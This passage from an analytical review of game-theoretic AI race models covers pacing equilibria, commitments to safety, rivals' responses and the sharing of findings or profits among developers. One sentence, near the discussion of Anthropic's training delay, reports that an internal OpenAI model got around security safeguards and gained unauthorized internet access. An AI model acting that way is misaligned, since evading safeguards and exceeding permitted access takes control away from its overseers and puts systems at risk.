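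Fiercer rivalry can make developers more willing to pace, because two developers that mostly take profit from each other gain little by advancing together. If $\beta$ rises from 1 to 1.9 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper one stays at 1. Each developer still races if it expects the other to.

### A leader that slows down

In the pacing equilibrium, a developer that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to wait for it. Once both are at the threshold, they pace. The follower's racing adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. A slower follower would make matters worse because the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to do so.

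Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in the range where both equilibria exist. The leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, or one year of full-speed work if a unit of time is ten years. It slows to half speed, and the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time, or two years. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, and its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the follower paces once it is level, the slowdown leads to permanent safety and the leader's payoff is 0.3699.

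Repeating the calculation at other hazards gives one row for each range:

| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4167 | 0.3791 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At 0.4, the leader loses by slowing down whatever the rival does, and would lose even more if the two then paced together. If it slowed anyway out of concern for safety, the race would begin two years later, when the follower caught up. Continuing to pace after that would not reduce the danger further, because the rival would then be the one above the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.4, the delay lowers the chance of disaster within ten years from 33 to 27 percent. That is about 17 percent of the reduction that a common rule to pace would achieve, and the share shrinks over longer periods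 because a permanent race eventually ends in disaster. If the two developers start level, one developer's restraint does not reduce the danger.

At 0.9, the leader gains 0.0251 from slowing down if the rival also paces and loses 0.0052 if the rival races on, so slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of the rival pacing is above 17 percent. The one-shot games in the previous section required far more confidence in the rival, because a player that guessed wrong could not change course. Here the leader can see that its rival is still racing and start racing too, having lost only its lead.

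A larger lead gives a developer more room to be careful, but it also makes waiting harder to justify, because the developer has more profit to lose. With a lead of 0.2, the leader must be 48 percent sure that its rival would pace. Above about 0.29, or three years of work, the leader does better to race permanently than to slow down immediately, even if it is certain that its rival would pace.

The result therefore depends on what the rival expects. A developer in the middle range cannot reach the safe outcome by slowing down if its rival has already decided to race at all times. Its slowdown has to convince the rival that a level race would not resume. If it does, both developers keep to the slow pace, and the leader's restraint achieves everything a common rule would. If it doesn't, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, the chance of disaster within ten years falls only from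 59 to 51 percent, about 14 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve.

At 1.2, the leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never stops racing. This is the only range in which a developer can gain by slowing down alone, and it gains only while it is ahead. A developer that is level with a rival that always races gives up profit by slowing down and faces the same danger as before. Amodei argued in November that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field. In the model, the leader has an advantage instead because only the leader can lower the hazard.

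Even when the hazard is high, a leader that is already above the threshold may speed ahead for a while before it waits. Fudenberg and Koh show this in an example where the threshold rises at a rate of 0.9 and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff. Safety research moves fast enough in this case that a short burst of racing adds little danger, and the leader earns more from its lead while the follower catches up.

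### The threat to resume racing

A threat can also sustain pacing. Under a grim trigger strategy, both developers pace until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever. For example, if the two developers are level and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 to each. If one speeds up, the other sees it and speeds up too, so the first gains no lead and gets 0.3448, the value of a joint race.

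The threat to race is credible because racing is also an equilibrium at this hazard. If one developer races, the other's best response is to race too. The racing equilibrium therefore helps sustain the slow one.

A promise to pace no matter what the rival does would work worse. A developer that races against a rival that never responds pulls steadily ahead, and its profit grows at $\alpha - g\beta$, or 1.5. In the example, racing is then worth $1/(3 + 0.9 - 1.5)$, or 0.4167, which is more than the 0.4 it gets from pacing. A developer too careful ever to race would therefore tempt its rival into racing. At a constant hazard of 1.2, racing against such a developer is worth only 0.3704, so two developers can pace without threatening each other at all.

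In this model, even a developer that fears disaster can carry out its threat to match a racing rival's speed, because the hazard depends only on whoever is ahead. Matching the rival adds no danger as long as the developer stays level with it or just behind. Where each developer's training runs are dangerous in themselves, as in Gan's model, carrying out the threat would be worse for a cautious developer than it is here, and its rival might doubt the threat.

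The argument does not depend on the exponential profit formula. For a wide class of profit functions, and provided the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is an equilibrium if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each developer at every point along the path. This condition is demanding because permanent pacing is not an equilibrium today if even one developer expects racing to become more profitable than pacing at some later capability.

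Under grim triggers, a single misreading would start a race that never ends. In the pacing equilibrium with a waiting leader, if one developer pulls slightly ahead, its rival races only until it catches up, and then both go back to pacing. With exponential profits, both arrangements can sustain pacing at the same hazards, so developers don't need grim triggers.

Cooperation between the developers can also be unsafe. If they are patient enough that $r + \lambda$ is below $\alpha$, and a constant hazard lies between the cutoffs, both can earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. One races for a long stretch while the other waits, and each keeps to its turn because deviating would set off a permanent joint race. The arrangement is dangerous because the developer whose turn it is carries the frontier above the threshold. This cannot happen in the main example, where $r + \lambda$ is 3.9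 and $\alpha$ is 2.

A developer has some protection even without an agreement. If it pauses and its rival runs ahead, the rival's capability creates the danger, and the rival's own profits give it a reason to wait for the threshold. By working backwards through a series of such pauses, Fudenberg and Koh calculate a minimum payoff that each developer can secure in any equilibrium, including those built on threats. Because no equilibrium can be so dangerous that it leaves the developers with less than this, the minimum payoff limits the chance of disaster by any given date. The proof requires the threshold to rise at more than half of full speed and the discount rate to be higher than $\alpha$.

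### Faster safety work and more patience

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. It does make racing less dangerous, because the leader pulls away from the threshold more slowly, and this alone would encourage racing. But it also narrows the difference in speed between racing and pacing, so a developer gives up less by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the last, the second effect is at least as strong as the first. In the example, where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, changing only $g$ gives:

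| Speed of the safety threshold | Lower cutoff | Effective hazard | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.6 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.6 | Pacing only |

In the example, speeding up safety research from 0.5 to 0.7 means that racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though it has become less dangerous. This result depends on how steeply the hazard rises with distance, which is about 6.4 per unit in the example. If it rose by less than 4 per unit, racing would remain an equilibrium however close the threshold's speed came to full speed, because the danger would never be enough to make a leader slow down alone.

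Patience affects the outcome through the same comparison, because the hazard rises as a race goes on and a patient developer gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. At the example's discount rate of 3, the effective hazard is 0.90. At a rate of 2 it rises to 1.12, and pacing is the only equilibrium. At a rate of 8 it falls to 0.41, and permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

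The developers must also start pacing early enough. In the example, two developers that are level with each other and slightly above the threshold pause until it reaches them. If they are more than about 0.65 above it, they keep racing, because the wait would take more than 1.3 units of time (13 years, on the reading above) and they would be exposed to the hazard for most of it. The incentive to pause disappears at the distances where the hazard is highest. Others are therefore more likely to follow a cautious developer that argues for pacing early than one that waits until the danger is obvious.

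### What the model takes for granted

The model has only two developers. With a third, the leader might not wait, since it would have to count on both followers to go slowly once they had caught up. But cooperation can survive with more developers if they can all observe one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and the hazard ends once all developers have stopped, Fudenberg and Koh prove that two fully rational developers stop by a certain capability level. They note that the argument extends to any number. The last developer still running wants to stop at that point even if its rivals' technology stays frozen. The one before it knows this, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The result relies on trust, because they also show that when each of two developers thinks it likely enough that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium is a race that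 ends in disaster.

In the race model, both developers always know each other's capabilities. If a developer could hide a new AI system until release, it could build a lead before its rival responds, and a slow pace at intermediate hazards would be harder to sustain.

In the model, the developers also agree on where the threshold is and how steeply the hazard rises above it, but no real developer knows either. Pacing along the threshold is perfectly safe in the model, which makes cooperation look better than it would if developers had to guess. If two developers placed the threshold at different heights, one could accuse the other of racing while both believed they were pacing. Under a grim trigger, that would be enough to start the race.

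In the model, neither developer can move the threshold, so safety research advances at the same speed whether they race or slow down. This probably understates what restraint can achieve, because a developer that slows down could put the computing power it saves into safety work. Amodei wants to use the extra time for that work.

Finally, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that care only about profit, not a pair in which one also counts society's losses. Their cutoffs suggest that a developer counting more of the harm would behave as if the hazard were higher, so it might be past the upper cutoff while its profit-minded rival was still in the middle range. If it were ahead, it would slow down without any assurance about its rival. It would also give the rival a chance to pace that neither would have offered if both cared only about profit and expected a race.

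## What rivals do when one developer slows down

The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down, watch its rival and start racing again. A developer with a strong safety preference might instead commit to caution whatever its rivals do. If the rivals believe this commitment, they choose their own speed and precautions expecting the developer not to race. A later section covers what makes such a commitment believable.

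Gan's model of three developers and an extension of the basic race model show how rivals respond. In both, the outcome depends mostly on whether the remaining developers still have someone to race. The percentages are meant to illustrate mechanisms, not to estimate real risk.

### When one team commits to full safety

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. All teams choose simultaneously, so none can commit in advance. The extension below is original to this reference. It assumes that one team commits to a safety level of 1 before the others choose, that everyone knows every team's capability, and that enmity is 1.

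Take two teams with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9:

- *Neither commits.* The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, which is 0.1. It scores 0.9, and the runner-up could match that only by taking no precautions at all. The chance of disaster is 90 percent.
- *The leader commits.* Its score drops to 1.0 − 1 = 0, so the runner-up can win with any safety level below 0.9. Winning is worth its own safety level and losing is worth nothing, so it chooses a level just under 0.9. The chance of disaster is about 10 percent.
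- *The runner-up commits.* Its score drops to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The leader can take full precautions, score 0 and still win, so the chance of disaster is zero.

The whole improvement comes from the response effect. The runner-up takes no precautions in the race, so if it carried on as before when the leader stepped back, it would win and cause a disaster for certain. Instead, it becomes careful because it no longer has a competitor to beat.

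Adding a third team with a capability of 0.85 doesn't change the result if nobody commits, because even with no precautions that team scores less than the leader's 0.9. If the leader commits, the other two race each other, and the stronger one wins with a safety level of only 0.05, its lead over the third team. If the runner-up commits, the leader's nearest rival is the third team, 0.15 behind, so the leader can win with a safety level of 0.15. If the third team commits, the top two race as before.

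| Who commits to full safety | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 90% |
| The leader | about 10% | 95% |
| The runner-up | 0% | 85% |
| The third team | – | 90% |

The winner's safety equals the gap in capability between the top two teams still racing. If the runner-up drops out, this gap can only widen. If the leader drops out, the gap becomes the one between the second and third teams, which may be wider or narrower. If the third team were at 0.7 instead of 0.85, the leader's commitment would lower the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

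A rule requiring full safety from every team would reduce the chance of disaster to zero. With two teams, the leader's commitment alone achieves 89 percent of that reduction. With three, the runner-up's commitment achieves about 6 percent of it, while the leader's raises the chance of disaster by an amount equal to about 6 percent of it.

Partial commitments can backfire even with two teams. If the leader commits to a safety level $s$ above 0.1, the runner-up wins with a level just under $s - 0.1$, so the chance of disaster is about $1.1 - s$. This chance is 95 percent if the leader commits to 0.15, 90 percent at 0.2 and 60 percent at 0.5. The leader has to more than double its precautions, to above 0.2, before the race becomes any safer.

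The effect of committing to full safety also depends on the size of the leader's lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is more than 0.5 ahead makes the race more dangerous by committing, because its rival can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader would have taken. For example, if the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.4, a leader that makes no commitment wins with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If it commits to full safety, the runner-up wins with a level just under 0.4, and the chance rises to about 60 percent.

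If the leader commits to safety, it loses the race, but it may still prefer to commit. Racing gives it an expected payoff of 0.1, because it wins with a safety level of only 0.1. If its enmity were below about 0.89 while the runner-up's stayed at 1, it would prefer that the runner-up win with a safety level of 0.9. The runner-up loses the race whether or not it commits, so committing does it no harm, and it gains if it values the leader's safe success at all.

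In this extension, the runner-up's caution always helps at least as much as the leader's, whereas Amodei thinks the leading company influences its rivals most. The claims concern different mechanisms, though, because the teams in this model have no recruits or customers who might spread one team's example to another.

The ranking stays the same when luck partly decides who wins. Suppose that a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins only 73 percent of the time, as in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues with a decisiveness of 10. With two teams, the chance of disaster is then 79 percent in the race, 24 percent if the leader commits and 10 percent if the runner-up does.

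### When one of Gan's three developers nearly stops

A committed team in the extension adds no danger, because only the winner's AI can go wrong. In Gan's model, a restrained developer still adds some danger, because each of the three developers creates part of it. The starting point is the race with 50 percent research and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. One developer then commits to a lower research share, and the other two choose their best responses.

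The table repeats Gan's results and adds a third column, calculated from Gan's figures, showing what would have happened if the rivals had not responded.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability if rivals had stayed at 50% | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability, common rule | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
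| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 66% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Rivals slow down in every row, but only a little. Their slowdown lowers risk by about 4 percentage points when one developer nearly stops, and by about 1 point in the other two rows. Most of the reduction in risk comes directly from the restrained developer's own slowdown.

Milder restraint lowers the risk less, by 7 percentage points in the bottom row compared with 18 in the top one. The share in the last column still rises as the restraint gets milder, because a common rule at 10 percent also achieves much less than one at 0.06 percent.

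### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

Rivals respond to a developer's restraint only through the prize, because they face the restrained developer's hazard at any speed. What changes is their chance of winning, $p$, which rises when a competitor falls back. One more month of head start raises a developer's payoff by the fraction

$$\kappa\,\frac{\Pi\,p\,(1-p)}{B + \Pi\,p}$$

where, as before, $\Pi$ is the prize, $B$ is the value of the developer's business and $\kappa$ is the contest sensitivity.

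A rise in $p$ works in two directions. The top of the fraction grows until $p$ reaches one half, because speed shifts the odds most when the contest is evenly balanced. This encourages rivals to speed up. The bottom grows too, because a developer with a better chance of the prize already has more to lose in a catastrophe, so a further improvement adds proportionally less. This encourages them to slow down. For developers that are level, so that $p = 1/N$, Gan shows that slowing down wins if

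$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

When one developer slows down, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than a certain multiple of what each developer has at stake anyway. That multiple is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. With two, each already has a one-half chance of winning, so any prize makes the rival slow down.

Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times the other stake, which puts a race between three developers on the boundary. There, rivals do not respond if one developer holds back slightly. Rivals do respond if that developer nearly stops, because the boundary condition covers only small changes. When one developer drops out, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to about a half, and the gain from a head start falls by a tenth. A rival's hurdle for another month of delay then falls from 8.3 to 7.5 percent, which is enough to cut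 its research from 50 to 35 percent.

Under the same formula, if one developer stops completely, its rivals slow down when $\Pi/B$ is above $N^2 - 3N + 1$, which is 1 for three developers and 5 for four. If the prize were worth only as much as the other stake, two rivals would not respond to a complete stop by the third, and would speed up slightly if it only slowed down. Gan assumes the size of the prize, and the assumed racing speed does not determine it, so the direction of the response depends on a number that nobody has measured.

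Putting two and four developers into Gan's model, with the same prize, shows how much depends on the number of competitors:

| Developers | Prize over own stake needed for rivals to slow, small restraint | The same, complete stop | Catastrophe probability, all race | Catastrophe probability, one at 0.06% | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | any prize | 53% | about 15% | about 80% |
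| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 81% | about 72% | about 12% |

When one of two developers slows down, the other is so far ahead that it gains little from speed, and it cuts its research from 11 percent to about 1.5 percent. With three developers, the other two still race each other. With four, the other three would like to go faster, but they have already reached the model's limit of 95 percent research. The committed team above produced the same pattern. Risk fell sharply when the team had one rival and rose or fell slightly when it had two.

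### How much 27 percent is worth

A fall of 18 percentage points is large for one developer out of three. Gan also calculates that if all three raise the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they race harder in response and the risk falls only to 54 percent. So one developer nearly stopping lowers the risk almost as much as a fivefold increase in that share by all three.

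The effect on the hazard itself is also larger than 27 percent. The developer's restraint and its rivals' response together remove about 41 percent of the cumulative hazard that the common rule would remove, although this developer created only a third of it.

In this model, moderate restraint lowers a developer's expected payoff only slightly. By Gan's formulas, a developer that cuts its research to 10 percent finishes in about 28 months, ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 19 percent. But the chance of catastrophe also falls by 7 percentage points, so everyone is more likely to survive to enjoy the winnings, and the developer's expected payoff falls by 3 percent at most.

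But even if the developer stops almost completely, the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. The developer would finish 49 months after its rivals and have a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, while each rival's would more than double, because the rivals would face less danger and one fewer competitor. Few developers would accept that, so the smaller effects in the lower rows are probably more relevant.

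Actual restraint has been much milder than even the bottom row. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and its other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If one developer in Gan's race finished 2 to 3 days later, the chance of catastrophe would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

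Anthropic's other measure, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, would matter more. Lifland projects that observing this wait throughout the takeoff period would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In Gan's race model, a four-week delay by one developer makes a difference of about 0.6 percentage points.

It is hard to tell whether rivals have responded to Anthropic's delay in model training. On the day Anthropic announced it, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay that echoed its concerns and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. But OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized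 internet access, so the two companies may have been reacting to the same dangers.

### Developers that can change course

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, which rules out more efficient ways of being careful. A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a single developer that is allowed to reach each level of capability up to 12 months late. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

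Even if safety research is less productive than in the baseline, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If one of three racing developers followed it and kept its findings to itself, the chance of catastrophe for the industry would be about 60 percent. That is close to the 57 percent in the top row of the table, but with a delay of 12 months instead of 51. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of the developer's services over five years. Assuming a fixed research share therefore exaggerates how far a developer must fall behind to remove its own part of the danger.

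Fixed shares also prevent rivals from reacting to what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's slowdown achieved about 14 percent of what a common rule would if the rival kept racing, and all of it if the rival slowed down too. A developer that commits once and for all, as in Gan's model, cannot get its rival to slow down by persuading it that a level race would not resume. It also cannot threaten to race again, which is one of the things that can keep a rival slow.

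People do seem to react to their rivals' behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players' unsafe choices depended on their opponent's earlier moves and on their position in the race. Once the analysis accounted for these, players' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict how unsafely they played. A rival in Gan's model responds to restraint only by recalculating its odds, whereas a human rival might also imitate the restraint or exploit it.

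### Developers that can change their safety spending

Every developer in Gan's model uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety, so a restrained developer gives its spare computing power to customers. Suppose it cuts research to 10 percent and moves the 40 percent this frees into safety research instead of giving it to customers. Its safety knowledge then grows twice as fast. Rivals make the same choices as before, because they care only about when it will finish. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 61 percent instead of 68.

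A developer that moved its computing power in this way would get about four fifths of the benefit of an almost total stop and keep a 19 percent chance of the prize. At 0.06 percent research, the move would lower the risk only from 57 to about 56 percent at best, because the developer itself would pose little remaining danger. Further reductions would have to come from making its rivals safer.

Rivals may also change how much they spend on safety. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, two players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In one version, a disaster does twice as much harm to one player as to the other, which makes the first player more cautious. If computing power becomes cheaper for the cautious player, its rival cuts corners to stay competitive, and the cautious player's extra safety may not make up for this. For some parameter values,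 it is safer to make computing power cheaper for the less cautious player, which then feels less pressure and spends more on safety.

The same reasoning suggests that a cautious player that falls back would relieve the pressure on its rival, as in the extension, where the runner-up went from no precautions to a safety level of almost 0.9 when the leader stepped aside. Gan's model leaves out this benefit because its rivals can change only their speed. But the result is uncertain because the price of computing power differs from a commitment to hold back, and with other inputs the safer choice is to help the cautious player. The paper also supports its claims with many numerical examples rather than proofs.

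Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. This is consistent with the other models, in which the benefit of a commitment depends on the number of competitors and the gaps between them.

### Developers that are not equal

Gan's model assumes that three developers start level and contribute equally to the danger. Starting level is a fair approximation for American companies, which Amodei describes as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong). A small lead also matters little in Gan's contest, where a developer three months ahead of two evenly matched rivals has about a 39 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent. But in the extension of the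 basic model, the highest score always wins, so a gap of 0.05 was enough to make the leader's caution harmful.

In Gan's model, the benefit of a developer's restraint depends more on how much of the industry's danger comes from its own systems than on how cautious it is. If the restrained developer created half of the danger instead of a third, cutting its research to 0.06 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 51 percent, even if its rivals did not respond. If it created only a tenth, the chance would fall to about 71 percent. A developer whose systems are already safer than its rivals' therefore has less danger to remove by slowing down.

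Gan's race also leaves out foreign developers. In the same passage, Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer counts as a fourth competitor, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than eight times the other stake, rather than three times. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth three times the other stake, so rivals would want to speed up.

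A foreign rival also limits how long a developer can slow down without losing the lead. Gan's companion paper cites an AI Futures Project estimate that, if the leader stopped completely, its closest rival would catch up in roughly twelve months. A 12-month delay would use up roughly all of that lead. A developer that stayed nearly stopped for the full 69 months in Gan's model would fall behind years before the end of that period.

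## What one developer can change by sharing findings or profits

A cautious developer can also try to change what its rivals gain by racing, without changing its own speed. It can give them its safety methods, its capability findings (what it learns about making AI more powerful) or part of its profits. As before, the percentages are meant to illustrate mechanisms and are not estimates of real risk.

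### Safety methods

Suppose that a developer discovers a method that makes safety research a quarter more productive, and gives it to everyone. In Gan's model, if the three racing developers kept half their computing power in capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead they speed up, and it falls only to 66 percent. Larger improvements follow the same pattern:

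| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe probability at the old speed | Research share developers then choose | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Better methods make each month of safety research more effective, but they also leave less danger for it to remove. At racing speed the second effect is larger, so waiting reduces the danger by less than before, while the prize rewards speed just as much. Less productive safety research also speeds developers up, as an earlier section showed, because Gan's baseline happens to lie close to the point where the benefit of waiting is greatest.

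Devoting more computing power to safety has a similar result. Raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent, because developers respond by raising their research share to 75 percent. If they had kept their old speed, Gan's formulas would put the chance at about 46 percent. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share lowers it to 4.1 percent. But Gan's payoff leaves out revenue from customers, and 75 percent for research plus 25 percent for safety leaves no computing power to serve them. Real companies might therefore offset less of the safety gain by speeding up research.

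These figures are relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls, audits and regular meetings on safety standards, but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord can lower risk only through safety work, and that developers would partly offset the gain.

The offset can also be complete. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which each company trades safety against performance. A shared breakthrough lets companies build more powerful systems at the same risk, and competition can push them to do so until AI is as dangerous as before. This stops when extra performance becomes too expensive. If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, they cannot trade a safety gain for performance,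 so the breakthrough makes them safer. A small improvement may therefore reduce risk more among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones. Gan's developers reach a similar limit at 95 percent research, beyond which they would keep all of any further gain.

In Gan's model, a developer still does better by sharing a safety method than by keeping it secret. If one developer kept the 1.25-times method to itself, only its own third of the hazard would shrink, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 72 percent, compared with 66 percent if it shared the method. The developer's expected payoff is about a fifth higher if it shares, because everyone's better chance of survival outweighs the one-month lead it would have gained from secrecy. The calculation assumes that the method has no commercial value. A developer would be more reluctant to share a method that also made its products more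 reliable.

### Capability findings

Giving rivals the means to build more powerful AI sounds like the opposite of caution. But Gan finds that it would remove the reason to race if every developer published every capability finding at once. All of them would then work from one shared frontier and finish together, at a date that depends on their average research share, $z$. Each developer's payoff becomes

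$$U_n = e^{-H(z)}\,e^{-rT(z)}\left(\frac{\Pi}{N} + B\right)$$

Each developer now has a $1/N$ chance of winning the prize at any speed, so it has no reason to race for it. The hazard externality disappears too. On a shared frontier, a developer's extra research brings the common finish forward by only a third as much as it would bring forward its own finish in a private race, and the developer still counts a third of the hazard. Because the benefit and the hazard shrink in the same proportion, the developer weighs them as it would under a common rule.

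Developers therefore slow to the pace a common rule would set, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent. The most impatient developer sets the pace, because the others cannot undo what it publishes. If one developer discounted future money at 9 percent a year instead of 3, the same formula would give a 12 percent chance.

One developer cannot produce this result if it is the only one to publish its findings. It would give up its chance of getting ahead, but its rivals could use its findings, keep theirs secret and go on racing each other.

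Even if all developers publish, Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short:

- *Releases come late.* A developer that publishes after six months can stay six months ahead, which in Gan's contest raises its chance of beating two level rivals from 33 to 44 percent.
- *Some research stays private.* A developer can still gain an advantage from whatever it does not publish.
- *Foreign rivals can read the findings too.* They need not publish anything in return. Gan leaves this out of the model, and notes that publishing only to domestic developers would require a limit on foreign access.

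Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them can build AI nearly as good as the best. Suppose making a finished system controllable takes another six months. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but one in a close race would lose its lead to someone less careful. A larger field is also more likely to include a developer willing to go ahead without the safeguards. Bostrom is more positive about openness about safety methods and goals.

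Gan and Bostrom disagree because they assume different things about the end of the race. Gan assumes that developers share everything up to the finish, so nobody can use the shared findings to complete the system privately, while Bostrom's model allows this. In the basic model's example, the leader is 0.2 ahead at an enmity of 0.5. If it publishes enough to halve its lead, its safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. Bostrom's case seems the better guide for a developer acting alone, since no developer can count on its rivals to publish their final steps.

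Sharing findings could also enable misuse, which Gan's model omits because it treats the danger as loss of control. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that decides when attackers and defenders, for example in computer security, receive its AI. The defender's protection depends on how far its capability exceeds the attacker's. Releasing the same model to both sides at once gives neither an advantage, whereas releasing it to defenders first makes attacks less frequent. Delaying wider release to protect defenders conflicts with the immediate publication that Gan's result needs. A developer could in principle share its findings with rival developers and defenders before the public, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

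### Sharing on condition that rivals hold back

A leader can also share some findings in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states racing towards transformative AI, where any research can cause accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research of its own, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to the best they can do without it, which may be a permanent race.

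The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it, and the leader is sure of finishing first. Accidents become rarer because only one side is experimenting. However, the leader continues its own research, so the risk from that research remains.

When everyday AI is valuable enough to keep even a distant laggard in the race, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing.

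Paying the laggard to stay out can fail in cases where sharing technology works. As the leader moves ahead, the laggard becomes less of a threat, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. For other inputs, only payments work.

Stafford and Trager also test whether the deal can hold without verification. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. The deal still holds for some inputs, for instance if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very harmful, because secret research is then not worthwhile. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This deal can also hold, but it collapses if the leader has a run of bad luck and has no discoveries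 left to share. Only one side can cheat unseen in each version, so neither shows that a deal would hold if both could.

Stafford and Trager draw a parallel with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which nuclear states promised help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also helped keep that number low, and some of the studies they cite find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. The same worry applies to AI, because a laggard that breaks the deal late starts from a much higher level than it would have reached alone.

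A cautious leader could offer such a deal on its own, but its rival would have to accept. If the leader published everything unconditionally, it would lose its bargaining power because it could no longer threaten to stop sharing. If both developers are companies, competition law might also forbid a deal in which one agrees not to compete.

### Profits

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that developers promise now to donate a large part of any extremely large future profits. Bova and colleagues put this promise into the basic race model. The winner donates a share $\tau$ (tau) of its prize to good causes. A number $d$ measures how bad developers consider those donations, on the same scale as enmity, where 0 is as good as winning and 1 is as bad as a disaster. If every developer signs, the race proceeds as if enmity had fallen from $e$ to

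$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

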